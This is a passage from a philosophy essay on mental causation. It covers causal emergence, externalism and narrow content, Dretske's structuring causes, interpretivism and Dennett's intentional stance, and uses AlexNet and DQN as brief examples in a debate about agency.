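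The amendment therefore seems principled as an account of what to hold fixed, but it does not give us a way to refute an epiphenomenalist. Every intervention it allows changes a wish and a neural state together, so the results would be the same if the neural state alone produced the effect and the wish only accompanied it. Someone who thinks that causing is producing can accept all the results and still say that the wish does nothing.

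### Effective information

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the strength of causal relations can be measured at each level of description, and that it is sometimes greater at a higher level than at the level below. They called this *causal emergence*. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) makes the same point as Yablo's pigeon example, using a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the air was necessary for that reading, but the exact positions and speeds of the molecules were not, since countless other arrangements would have produced it.

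The original measure was *effective information*. We set the system to each of its possible states equally often and see how much its state tells us about the next one. If $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, then effective information is

$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - \text{average of } H(\text{next state, given the present state}).$$

Suppose that a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability ⅓. The fourth state always stays put. If we start the system in each state a quarter of the time, it also ends up in each state a quarter of the time, so the first term is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The uncertainty that remains once we know the present state is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits for each of the first three states and zero for the fourth. The average is $0.75 \times 1.585 \approx 1.19$ bits, so

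$$EI \approx 2 - 1.19 = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Grouping the first three states into one gives a system with two states, and it always stays in the one it starts in. If we start it in each state half the time, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarse description captures more causation than the detailed one.

Critics object to the choice of interventions. In the detailed description, we put the system in one of the first three states three-quarters of the time. In the coarse description, we put it in the corresponding group only half of the time. If we use the same proportions for both, the gain disappears. Starting in the group three-quarters of the time gives

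$$0.75 \log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} + 0.25 \log_2 4 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

exactly the score of the detailed description. Conversely, if we start the detailed system in its fourth state half of the time and in each of the others a sixth of the time, it also scores 1 bit. In this example, the whole gain comes from changing the interventions.

Hoel acknowledges the criticism, and in 2025 he replaced effective information with a theory based on two other quantities, each running from 0 to 1. *Determinism* is high when each state leaves little doubt about the next, and *specificity* is high when different states have different effects. A level's score is the sum of the two minus 1. The earlier theory picked out a single best level, whereas the new one follows a series of groupings from the most detailed level upwards and credits each level with whatever it adds.

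In the four-state system, the detailed level has a determinism of about 0.41 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.41. Grouping two of the first three states raises the score to 0.58, and adding the third raises it to 1. On this theory, the first grouping therefore contributes 0.17 and the second contributes 0.42.

The revision still gives every state at each level equal weight. If we weight the two final groups three to one, to match the interventions on the four original states, the coarse level scores 0.81 instead of 1. That is still well above the four-state level's 0.41, but both levels now carry the same information, 0.81 bits. The scores differ because the revision divides this information by the most that a system with that number of states could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

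Unlike the detailed description, the coarse one leaves no uncertainty about its own next state. But someone who knew that the system was in the first of the four states could also be certain that it would stay in the group. The coarse description leaves out details that make no difference to the group, and it predicts nothing that the detailed one doesn't. If a brain worked like this, the measure could help us find the groups of neural states that matter for behaviour, but it would not show that a wish has any influence beyond that of the neural state that realises it.

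### The dual-laws model

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi think that no coarse-graining can cause what happens at the level below, because a coarse-graining changes only when the lower level does. They propose a system whose higher level contains something else, an index, which they say can change independently and has its own laws.

The lower level consists of quantities such as the strengths of connections between neurons. Groups of these quantities realise mathematical functions, each of which supervenes on its group. The *index* lists some of these functions in an order that forms an equation. A feedback process then adjusts the lower-level quantities until the equation is true.

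Suppose, for example, that one quantity is $a = 3$ and realises the function "multiply by $a$", while another is $b = 2$ and realises "add $b$". One index requires the two functions to give the same result in either order. For a number $d$, adding first gives $3(d + 2) = 3d + 6$ and multiplying first gives $3d + 2$, so the error is 4. Feedback changes $a$ or $b$ until the error is zero, for instance when $a = 1$. Another index requires multiplying twice to give the same result as multiplying once. Feedback then moves $a$ towards 0 or 1 and does not change $b$.

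Switching the index changes the equation, and $a$ and $b$ change only later, through feedback. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that one can intervene on the index while holding the base fixed, so that Baumgartner's objection does not apply and Woodward's amendment is unnecessary. They suggest that beliefs and desires could be indices of this kind, and that the law by which the index changes plays the role of "I". If the index never changed, they say, the higher level would be epiphenomenal.

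This argument depends on what "the base" includes. The index does not supervene on $a$ and $b$, but it does supervene on the system's whole physical state, because any actual system has to store the index somewhere, in the firing of some neurons or the settings of some switches, and it cannot change unless those change. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, accept this. In their model, a separate neural circuit changes the index, and they write that the index's dynamics depend on "the physical states representing" it. They also show that the whole model can be restated as a single-level physical system in which physical states determine all the changes.

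The model therefore describes one physical part of a system controlling another, as a thermostat's dial controls a heater. You can turn the dial without touching the heater, and the room later gets warmer. This is causation, but it does not show that the dial follows laws that physics does not fix.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) offer a different defence in *Causal Stance*, arguing that physics describes how states determine one another but not which are causes. The equation $f = ma$ relates force and acceleration without identifying either as the cause, whereas an engineer knows that we change a thing's acceleration by changing the force on it, and not usually the reverse. They conclude that physics requires determinism but not completeness, which is a claim about causes. Completeness can be false, they say, because mental changes at the higher level affect physical changes at the lower level.

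*Causal Stance* is right that the equations do not label causes. But completeness fails in its model only because it classifies the index as mental and reserves "physical" for the lower-level quantities. It also says that the higher level includes additional physical things that select and order the functions, and that nothing non-physical is involved. If we count those things as physical, the changes in $a$ and $b$ have physical causes again. Kim's question can also be asked without calling physical laws causal: if earlier physical states determine where the man's finger goes, what does his wish contribute?

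The same question arises for the index, because no one could change it while holding fixed the state of the memory that stores it, just as no one could change the man's wish while holding fixed its neural realiser. Ohmura and colleagues would need the amendment they reject to say that the index itself, and not only the memory state, makes a difference.

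## How what a belief is about can affect behaviour

A man's wish for light could make his finger move even if what the wish is about played no part in causing the movement. In Dretske's example, a soprano's note shatters a glass, but the note's meaning is irrelevant to the shattering. The content of a mental state may be just as irrelevant to how our muscles move, especially if that content depends partly on things outside our heads.

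### Externalism

*Externalism* is the view that the content of many intentional states depends on a person's surroundings and history as well as on what is inside the body. Putnam made the view popular in 1975 with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. Suppose Lilian, on Earth, believes that there is water in the glass in front of her. Her double on Twin Earth is in the same neural state, but she has never had any contact with H₂O, and her belief is about XYZ. (Human bodies contain water, but we could tell the same story about a substance that they do not contain.)

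Lilian and her double both reach for the glass, and their arms move in the same way. This suggests an argument:

- If two people are physically alike inside and receive the same stimuli, their bodies move in the same way.
- Two such people can have beliefs with different contents.
- So the contents of their beliefs make no difference to how their bodies move.

Dretske compared beliefs with coins in a vending machine. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Gus puts in a quarter. The coin is a quarter because a United States mint produced it, but the machine responds to its shape and weight, so it would have treated a counterfeit with the same shape and weight in the same way. The machine's makers rely on things with this shape and weight nearly always being quarters.

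The main replies to Kim do not solve this problem. If Lilian's belief is a neural state, it can move her arm, but its content is not one of its neural properties. The neural state does not guarantee the content, since her double has the same neural state but a belief with different content. Woodward's test also seems to count against content. We can change where the coin came from while holding its shape and weight fixed, and the machine still works. Similarly, we can imagine changing what Lilian's belief is about while holding her brain fixed, and her arm still moves.

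*It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) argues that even if a state would have had the same effects without its content, it doesn't follow that the content has no effects. Lalor has a point. If a bullet kills a man, the gun that fired it helped cause his death, even though an identical bullet from another gun would also have killed him. Similarly, something in a state's history can matter because it produced the state. But we still need to know how content could be part of that history.

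### Narrow content

Some philosophers think that beliefs also have a *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the believer. They call the content that differs between Lilian and her double *broad content*. In 1987 Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from surroundings to broad content. For Lilian's belief, the function gives "there is H₂O in the glass" on Earth and "there is XYZ in the glass" on Twin Earth. Her double's belief has the same function, and so the same narrow content. Physical duplicates always share narrow content, so it could be among the inner properties that move their arms.

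The Stanford entry objects that someone could equally say that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit have the same "narrow value". Their shape and weight affect the machine, but calling these properties a kind of value would not show that value affects it. Similarly, narrow content may be content only in name. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, holds that truth conditions are what all representations have in common, and Fodor's function has none until we add the surroundings.

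A defender of narrow content could put the shared content into words, perhaps as "the glass contains some of the drinkable liquid that comes from the taps". This has truth conditions, but "taps" and "drinkable" may also get their meanings partly from the believer's surroundings. Narrow content might still help a psychologist explain why both women reach, but it does not show that Lilian's thinking about *water* made any difference.

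### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit hold that mental properties are causally relevant but not causally efficacious. They compare content to a computer program, which ensures that events in the machine will produce a certain result but is not itself one of those events. In another of their examples, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule's impact may have started the crack, but the water's temperature explains the cracking because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough to crack it.

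Likewise, the fact that Lilian believes there is water in the glass and wants some ensures that she is in one of many possible neural states that would move her arm towards it. This *program explanation* provides information that a description of her neurons would not, namely that she would still have reached for the glass if her neurons had fired slightly differently.

But the coin's being a quarter also makes it nearly certain that it has the right shape and weight. "He got a drink because he put in a quarter" is a good explanation, although the machine did not respond to the coin's origin. If content explains behaviour only in this way, it no more causes behaviour than the coin's origin causes the machine to release the drink. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, but it will disappoint anyone who wanted content to be a cause. The account also assumes that beliefs about water go with neural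 states that lead people towards water when they want it, which we might have hoped it would explain.

Someone could instead return to the idea that mental and physical properties explain different features of behaviour. Lilian's movement is indeed an attempt to get water, whereas her double's is an attempt to get XYZ. But Lilian's movement counts as an attempt to get water only because a belief and a desire about water caused it. It doesn't follow that their being about water helped to move her arm.

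### Structuring causes

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to give content a causal role by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off a process, and a *structuring cause* explains why the process happens the way it does. His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat. A drop below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone connected it that way.

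Dretske also thinks that behaviour is the whole process of an inner state $C$ causing a bodily movement $M$, not just the movement. So when we ask why Lilian raised her arm, we are asking why $C$ caused $M$, and the answer can be a structuring cause.

Suppose that a young bird lives among striped insects that make it sick, and that no harmless insects nearby look like them. On Dretske's account, the bird comes to have a belief that affects its behaviour in four steps:

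1. *Indication.* The bird's visual system enters state $C$ only when a striped insect is in view. Since all the striped insects nearby are noxious, $C$ indicates a noxious insect. In Dretske's strict sense, this means that, given the background conditions, the probability of a noxious insect when $C$ occurs is 1.
2. *Recruitment.* At first, the bird pecks when it is in $C$, and it gets sick. It then learns to turn away. If $C$ had not gone with noxious insects, pecking would not have made the bird sick, and $C$ would not have come to cause turning away.
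3. *Function.* Because learning gave $C$ control of this movement on account of what $C$ indicated, $C$ now has the function of indicating noxious insects. It can therefore misrepresent. If a harmless striped fly arrives later, $C$ occurs and the bird wrongly represents the fly as noxious.
4. *Explanation.* When the bird next sees a striped insect, the sight triggers $C$ and $C$ triggers the turn. But $C$ causes turning away, and not pecking, because it indicated noxious insects.

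Desires play a role at the second step. For Dretske, a basic desire for a result is a tendency to form links between inner states and movements when those movements lead to that result. A bird that wants palatable food tends to repeat movements that have brought it such food.

The account explains why beliefs tend to lead to suitable behaviour, which program explanation assumed. It also answers the argument from doubles. Although changing what $C$ indicates today would not change how the bird moves if its brain stayed the same, changing the insects during learning would have changed its brain.

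Critics reply that even during learning, the brain responds only to signals inside it, not to the insects outside. This objection seems weak, because the insects caused those signals. It is harder to say exactly what $C$ is about, because during learning $C$ indicated both stripes and noxiousness, and both facts helped the bird to learn.

### Whether the explanation comes too late

The bird has already finished learning by the time it turns away today. The Stanford entry objects that we normally think of beliefs as relevant to what is happening now, not to how the brain came to be as it is. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a related complaint from Dretske's critics, that he explained why a *type* of state causes a type of movement but not what content contributes each time. The paper tries to fill this gap by extending Dretske's own account of behaviour.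 *Mental Contents in a World of Causes* also argues that contents can be triggering causes.

In some cases, a state's relation to the world helps maintain its effect on behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. If the pellets turned bitter, the bird would soon stop eating them, so the correlation between its visual state and good food helps maintain the habit. By contrast, a bird that avoids striped insects never finds out whether they are still noxious. Its habit could survive for years after the insects became harmless, and then only the past correlation would explain it.

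Ludwig raises a more serious problem about timing. $C$ represents noxious insects only after it has acquired the function of indicating them, and it acquires this function only by coming to cause the turn. So $C$'s representing noxious insects cannot explain why it came to cause the turn. It came to do so because it already *indicated* them. Dretske's defenders can say that when we cite a belief's content, we are referring to this earlier fact. Ludwig asks why, in that case, we don't just cite the earlier fact.

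I think that should read as a limit on what Dretske can claim, though not as a refutation of everything he wanted.

The fact that gives $C$ its content also explains why $C$ has its effect. This may satisfy a naturalist who wants to know why beliefs and behaviour fit together, but not someone who thinks content itself must be the cause.

Ludwig also points out that most beliefs have no typical effect. If someone believes you have insulted him, he may do nothing, insult you back, hit you or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. If learning recruited his inner state to cause one of these, the state's content would not explain why it later causes another. Dretske could say that learning recruits the state for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on the person's other beliefs and desires. But simple reward and punishment strengthen particular links,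 and Ludwig doubts they could produce such a role, so the account works better for the bird than for Lilian.

### Swampman and natural selection

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. But his inner states have no history, so on Dretske's account learning has not recruited any of them and he has no beliefs. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the intuition that he must have beliefs because he has the same organs and senses as we do and laughs if you tickle him. Ludwig makes a similar point about a person who has existed for only five minutes. We would readily cite his reasons to explain what he did, and so would he.

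Dretske's defenders can reply that Swampman moves as Davidson does, but for a different reason. Davidson's brain leads him to his house because of what its states indicated in the past, whereas Swampman's does so by an enormous coincidence. They can add that a theory of what beliefs actually are need not fit every imaginary case. These replies make the theory consistent, but it is still odd that Swampman could hold a conversation without believing anything. Someone who thinks content is whatever an interpreter would assign to make sense of behaviour can avoid this result.

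Swampman is a general problem for *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which content depends on biological or learned functions. Ruth Millikan, its best-known defender, usually traces these functions to natural selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier hearts survive and be copied, and a malformed heart has this function even if it cannot pump.

On Millikan's theory, a representation need not be a reliable indicator of what it represents. A beaver that senses danger splashes the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Even if most splashes are false alarms, a splash still means danger, because taking cover helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. Her theory therefore explains error more easily than Dretske's, which needs a period of learning in which no errors occur.

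Dretske nevertheless insisted that the link between an inner state and behaviour must be learned if what the state indicates is to explain the behaviour. A moth that dives when it hears a bat has inherited the link between hearing and diving. It would have inherited the same link even if its own inner state had indicated nothing, so what that state indicates does not explain why the moth dives. According to Butlin, Dennett objected that it is unclear why the link must come from learning and not from evolution or design. If the aim is to explain why the link exists, the history of an animal's ancestors seems to do this as well as the animal's own history.

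### Plants, thermostats and trained systems

Dretske (1999), in *Machines, plants and animals*, applies the learning requirement to agency. He holds that an action is behaviour governed by thought, which takes more than an inner state that tracks the world and causes a useful response. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have an inner state that tracks the season and causes the change. A thermostat has one that tracks the temperature and turns on the heating. Dretske counts neither as an agent, because evolution set up the link in the plant and a designer set it up in the thermostat. Butlin thinks that excluding such cases is not, by itself, a satisfying defence of the learning requirement.

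Some machines can meet this requirement. Butlin considers AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network receives an image and gives each category a probability. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's connections. Eventually, a certain pattern of activity occurs in response to images of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the output partly because the pattern occurred in response to pandas, so the network meets Dretske's conditions. Experimenters could alter the pattern to test whether it causes the output, but Dretske's conditions also concern how that link arose.

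Butlin thinks that AlexNet performs a function without pursuing a goal, and concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. He adds that an agent must produce outputs because of what they lead to. AlexNet's outputs do not affect which image comes next, but a system that learns by *reinforcement* receives rewards, and its outputs affect its later inputs. DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games, estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

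$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $a'$ is the best action in the new state $s'$. Suppose that pressing a button earns no points but leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the present estimate for pressing the button is 0, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. The system raises its estimate and becomes more likely to press the button, although pressing it earned nothing at the time.

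The later reward is then part of the structuring cause of the button press. Dretske's account of desire comes close to Butlin's requirement, since it concerns movements a creature learns to make because of their results. Yet in 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, as Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier. A network whose connections come from training seems both artificial and a product of learning.

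A new copy of a trained network is a harder case. The copy has learned nothing, so it fails Dretske's conditions if we read them strictly. But its connections, unlike those in Swampman's brain, exist because of what the original network's states indicated. Dretske could count the original's training as part of the copy's history, but it would then be hard to explain why a moth's history does not include its ancestors' experiences.

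## Ascribing beliefs and goals to predict a physical system

Dretske and Millikan start with an inner state and use its history to determine what it is about, while *interpretivists* start with the whole person. Interpretivists hold, roughly, that someone believes there is milk in the fridge if assuming she believes it makes the best sense of her behaviour. This makes it fairly easy to see how beliefs could depend on physical facts, but harder to see how they could cause anything.

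### How physical facts could settle what someone believes

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, and his whole physical history. We don't yet know what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. Lewis asks how the facts we know determine the ones we don't. He wants to know what makes it true that Karl has these beliefs and desires and not others. He isn't proposing a way of getting to know people, since nobody ever has this much information.

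His answer is that a correct interpretation of Karl must satisfy certain constraints. One is *rationality*: the beliefs and desires we ascribe should give Karl good reasons for his bodily movements. Lewis spells this out with decision theory. Suppose Karl is sitting in the dark and flips a switch. We might say that he is 90% confident that the switch works the lamp, that light is worth 10 to him, and that reaching for the switch costs him 1. The expected value of flipping it is then

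$$0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8,$$

which is better than the 0 he gets by sitting still. If we had said that he was only 5% confident, the result would have been −0.5, and his movement would have made no sense.

Rationality alone excludes very little, since Karl's movement would be just as reasonable if he believed that the switch rang a bell in Peru and badly wanted to ring it. The other main constraint, *charity*, deals with such cases. Davidson said that we should try to find a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. Lewis thinks it more charitable to allow Karl the mistakes that we would have made with his evidence. In his view, the same way of learning from evidence should lead from our experience to our beliefs and from Karl's experience to his, and we should share a set of basic values with him. Lewis asks for only an approximate match, because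 Karl's upbringing may, for example, have taught him to like raw eel.

Lewis's four other constraints concern language, where he and Davidson differ. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that someone who does not understand a speaker's language cannot start with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, and so must work out meanings and beliefs together. Lewis thinks this relies too heavily on what people say. He prefers to determine Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour, and only then work out what his words mean.

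According to Lewis, the constraints come from common sense and more or less define belief and desire. If so, anything that satisfies them well enough *is* Karl's set of beliefs and desires. This would explain why physical duplicates with the same history think alike, but it leaves open whether several interpretations might satisfy the constraints equally well.

### Three stances, a lectern and a Martian

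Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, develops a similar idea by asking how we predict what things will do. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances:

- *The physical stance*: we find out what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when she predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner.
- *The design stance*: we assume that a thing will do what it is designed to do. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though not if someone has filled it with liquid helium.
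- *The intentional stance*: we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

A chess player usually has many legal moves, but only about half a dozen are worth considering. By taking the intentional stance, her opponent can ignore the rest when predicting her move. Dennett claims that if this stance lets us make many reliable predictions about a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense.

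If a system has beliefs whenever ascribing them predicts its behaviour, too many things seem to have beliefs. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance often gives us predictions that we could not practically get otherwise.

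But what is practical depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so clever that they could predict everything we do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. If something is a believer only when we need the intentional stance to predict it, then we are believers from our own point of view but not from the Martians'.

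Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have not understood what happened. Multiple realisation therefore applies to behaviour as well as to brains.

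He adds a story about a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She repeats the caller's news that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating every swerve and stop on the road, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

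The story is less convincing than the stockbroker example. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that a Martian who could only calculate forwards, one moment at a time, would be just as amazed by a human who looked at a rugged slope, saw nothing a rock could get stuck on, and predicted that the rock would cross a line painted halfway down. Nobody thinks the rock has beliefs, so the Martian is puzzled by prediction from a known end point, which need not involve minds.

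### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says more about what the Martians would miss. He printed pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white, forming five black bars. He then added different amounts of random noise to the pictures. We can send any such picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so the nine exceptions take about 90.

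With a quarter of the dots wrong, a list of exceptions would be longer than the full list of colours, but a more efficient code would still need only about

$$900 \times \left(0.25 \log_2 4 + 0.75 \log_2 \tfrac{4}{3}\right) \approx 730 \text{ bits},$$

plus a short description of the bars. With half of them wrong, mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. People differ in which patterns they notice, but not in which patterns would shorten the data.

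His other example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. This rule determines everything that happens. Someone could in principle build a chess computer out of patterns of cells, using about ten trillion cells. An observer who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next configuration by working out a good chess move, instead of applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps.

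In Dennett's Game of Life example, describing the grid as a chess player mainly saves computation. The starting arrangement and Conway's rule already describe the grid's whole future exactly, in far fewer bits than a list of every cell at every step. Dennett can accept this because his test for a pattern requires only a description that improves on the full list, not the shortest possible one. But the orbits of the planets also pass that test, so passing it shows that a pattern is objective, not that it is a pattern of beliefs and desires.

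Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, suggests a further condition, that we should ascribe beliefs and desires only where no single mechanism accounts for the same behaviour. A thermostat fails this condition because its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, which explains everything that a supposed desire to keep the room at about 68 would explain. An animal looking for food meets it. The animal may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to all sorts of sights, smells and sounds, and these episodes have in common only that it had evidence that what it did would get it food. The condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether we know of one, so a Martian's cleverness makes no difference to it.

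### The ball and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley think Dennett's account is circular, because he explains the intentional stance in terms of belief and desire, and belief in terms of the intentional stance. They try to avoid this by imagining a scientist who has no concept of minds and reasons only about physical things. They ask whether she would ever need anything like a belief or a goal.

A scientist receives a strange blob, one centimetre across, and an automatic experiment. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged surface and falls through one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart. The blob always starts at the same place on the floor below, and a line divides the floor between the chutes. The scientist sees only a few measurements from each trial: which chute the ball fell through and when, where the blob ended up, and its top speed. She finds that the ball always falls within five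 seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob is also directly under the chute the ball falls through within five seconds. The blob never exceeds a certain speed.

She can now predict which side of the line the blob will be on at three seconds, although she has never observed it at that time. Suppose the line is five centimetres from each chute and the blob's top speed is two centimetres per second. If the blob will be under the left chute at five seconds, then at three seconds it must be within four centimetres of that chute, and so already on the left. She has inferred the middle of the blob's path from the beginning, the end and a limit on its speed. McGregor and Chrisley call this inference *temporal interpolation*.

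McGregor and Chrisley check the reasoning with probabilities. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 trials the ball starts in a way that normally sends it left, but in 1% of those 500, or five trials, it goes right. Suppose also that the blob ends up under the wrong chute in 100 of the 1,000 trials. Even if all 100 mistakes fell among the 500 "left" starts, the blob would go right in at most 105 of them, and so left in at least 79%. They give a slightly more cautious figure of 78%.

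The scientist could in principle predict the blob by reasoning forwards from the ball's release. But the surface is so rugged that the starting positions that send the ball left form a long list of numbers with no obvious pattern. "The blob ends up where the ball does" is a much shorter description. If the ball went left whenever it started to the left, she would have no reason to mention where it ended up.

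The scientist can now treat the end point as a goal, but she has no equivalent of a belief yet. For all she knows, something like magnetism draws the blob to the ball. McGregor and Chrisley compare her with a young child taking the Sally–Anne test. In the test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and then another doll, Anne, moves it to a different box. When asked where Sally will look for it, young children tend to point to where the marble is now.

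The second experiment supplies the missing part. The surface is inside a box, which is open when the ball starts but closes soon afterwards. The scientist then switches on a magnet inside the box, which diverts the ball to the other chute. Her earlier rule implies that the blob will go to the new chute. But the box is lead-lined and hangs from cables in a vacuum, so she has good reason to think that nothing the magnet does can reach the blob. She reasons as follows:

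1. Causes outside the blob can affect it only by affecting something at its boundary.
2. So the blob's movement depends only on its inner state when the box closes and on what happens at its boundary afterwards.
3. The magnet changes neither of these in time.
4. So the blob will move as it would have moved without the magnet, towards the old chute.

In the story, the scientist correctly predicts that the blob will go to the wrong place, using statistics in which it nearly always goes to the right one. She does this by asking what would have brought it under the ball in a normal trial. The blob behaves as though it had the goal of being under the ball and falsely believed that the ball would come out of the old chute.

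McGregor and Chrisley conclude that explanations of this kind are appropriate whenever three conditions hold:

- Starting from certain conditions, a system tends to bring about a certain outcome.
- The most practical way to predict what it does in between is from those conditions and that outcome together.
- Some event can prevent the outcome without affecting the system's behaviour until it is too late.

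They claim these conditions are sufficient, but don't claim they are necessary. They call the argument heuristic and do not try to explain why such systems exist. They argue only that the scientist has reason to use ideas that resemble beliefs and goals, and deliberately take no position on whether the blob has either.

This caution is wise, because a stone can meet the conditions. Suppose we know only that a certain thrower almost always hits the window she aims at. We can then predict where the stone will be halfway through its flight. If someone removes the window after she throws, the stone will still fly to where the window was, as though it believed the window was still there. Once we measure the stone's speed and direction, we no longer need to ascribe this belief to it, but the second condition depends on what is practical for a particular observer. McGregor and Chrisley therefore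 avoid Dennett's circularity but do not entirely escape the problem of the Martian.

Another difference between the blob and the stone is that the thrower aimed the stone. To reach the old chute after the box has closed, the blob itself must somehow have got from the ball's early movement to the place where the ball would come out, which the scientist found too complicated to do. This is a reason to think that something inside the blob deserves to be called a belief, but it concerns how the blob works.

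### Whether an ascribed belief can be a cause

The ball's arrival at the old chute cannot have made the blob go there, because the ball never arrived. McGregor and Chrisley compare their reasoning to Aristotle's *final causes*, which explain things by what they lead to, but only the scientist's inference runs backwards from the outcome. The blob's inner state or something at its boundary must be what moves it. So if its "belief" is a cause, ascribing the belief must be a way of describing that inner state.

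Dennett denies that his view makes beliefs epiphenomenal. Suppose a restaurant puts up a "Free Lunch" sign. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and changing its typeface will affect turnout less than changing its meaning. He says anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has "ipso facto discovered a causal power".

Prediction alone cannot establish causation, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Dennett adds that we must be able to test the pattern by changing one thing and seeing what else changes, which brings him close to the view that causes are difference-makers. If we tell Karl that the bulb has burned out, we change his brain, and he leaves the switch alone. An interpretivist can say that "he believes the switch works the lamp" describes his physical condition very broadly, and that this condition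 makes a difference to what he does.

The interpretivist cannot say that Karl's belief is his behaviour, because the belief would then include the very action it is supposed to explain, his flipping the switch. The belief has to be something that was already true of him before he moved. Bennett avoids the issue by arguing that beliefs and desires explain behaviour, whether or not they cause it, because they group together episodes that chemistry would not. That may justify the explanations, but a naturalist who thinks that Karl's wish moved his finger still needs an account of how the wish caused the movement.

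Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks the two may match but doubts that they have to. He produced another set of bars by starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly giving small groups of dots the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step in the process had specified them. Similarly, many untidy processes in the brain might together produce behaviour that we can describe neatly in terms of beliefs.

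### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation but differ in intelligence, because they process information differently inside. He imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line in it. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

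Block's machine would seem as intelligent as anyone, and we could predict its answers by treating it as a person with beliefs and desires. But it only looks up its answers in a list, and the intelligence in them seems to belong to the people who made the list. The example supports the realist's objection that we can predict a system's behavior without knowing what sort of mechanism produces it, and that having beliefs depends partly on the mechanism.

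Dennett's best reply is that nothing like this machine could exist. Even with only 1,000 sensible choices for each remark, a conversation of twenty remarks could go in $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ ways, while the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Dennett points out that a slight increase in what a system has to deal with can make its design vastly more complicated. A brain is finite and fast, so it must represent things compactly and flexibly. In practice, his test of behaviour therefore puts what he calls a "severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a believer.

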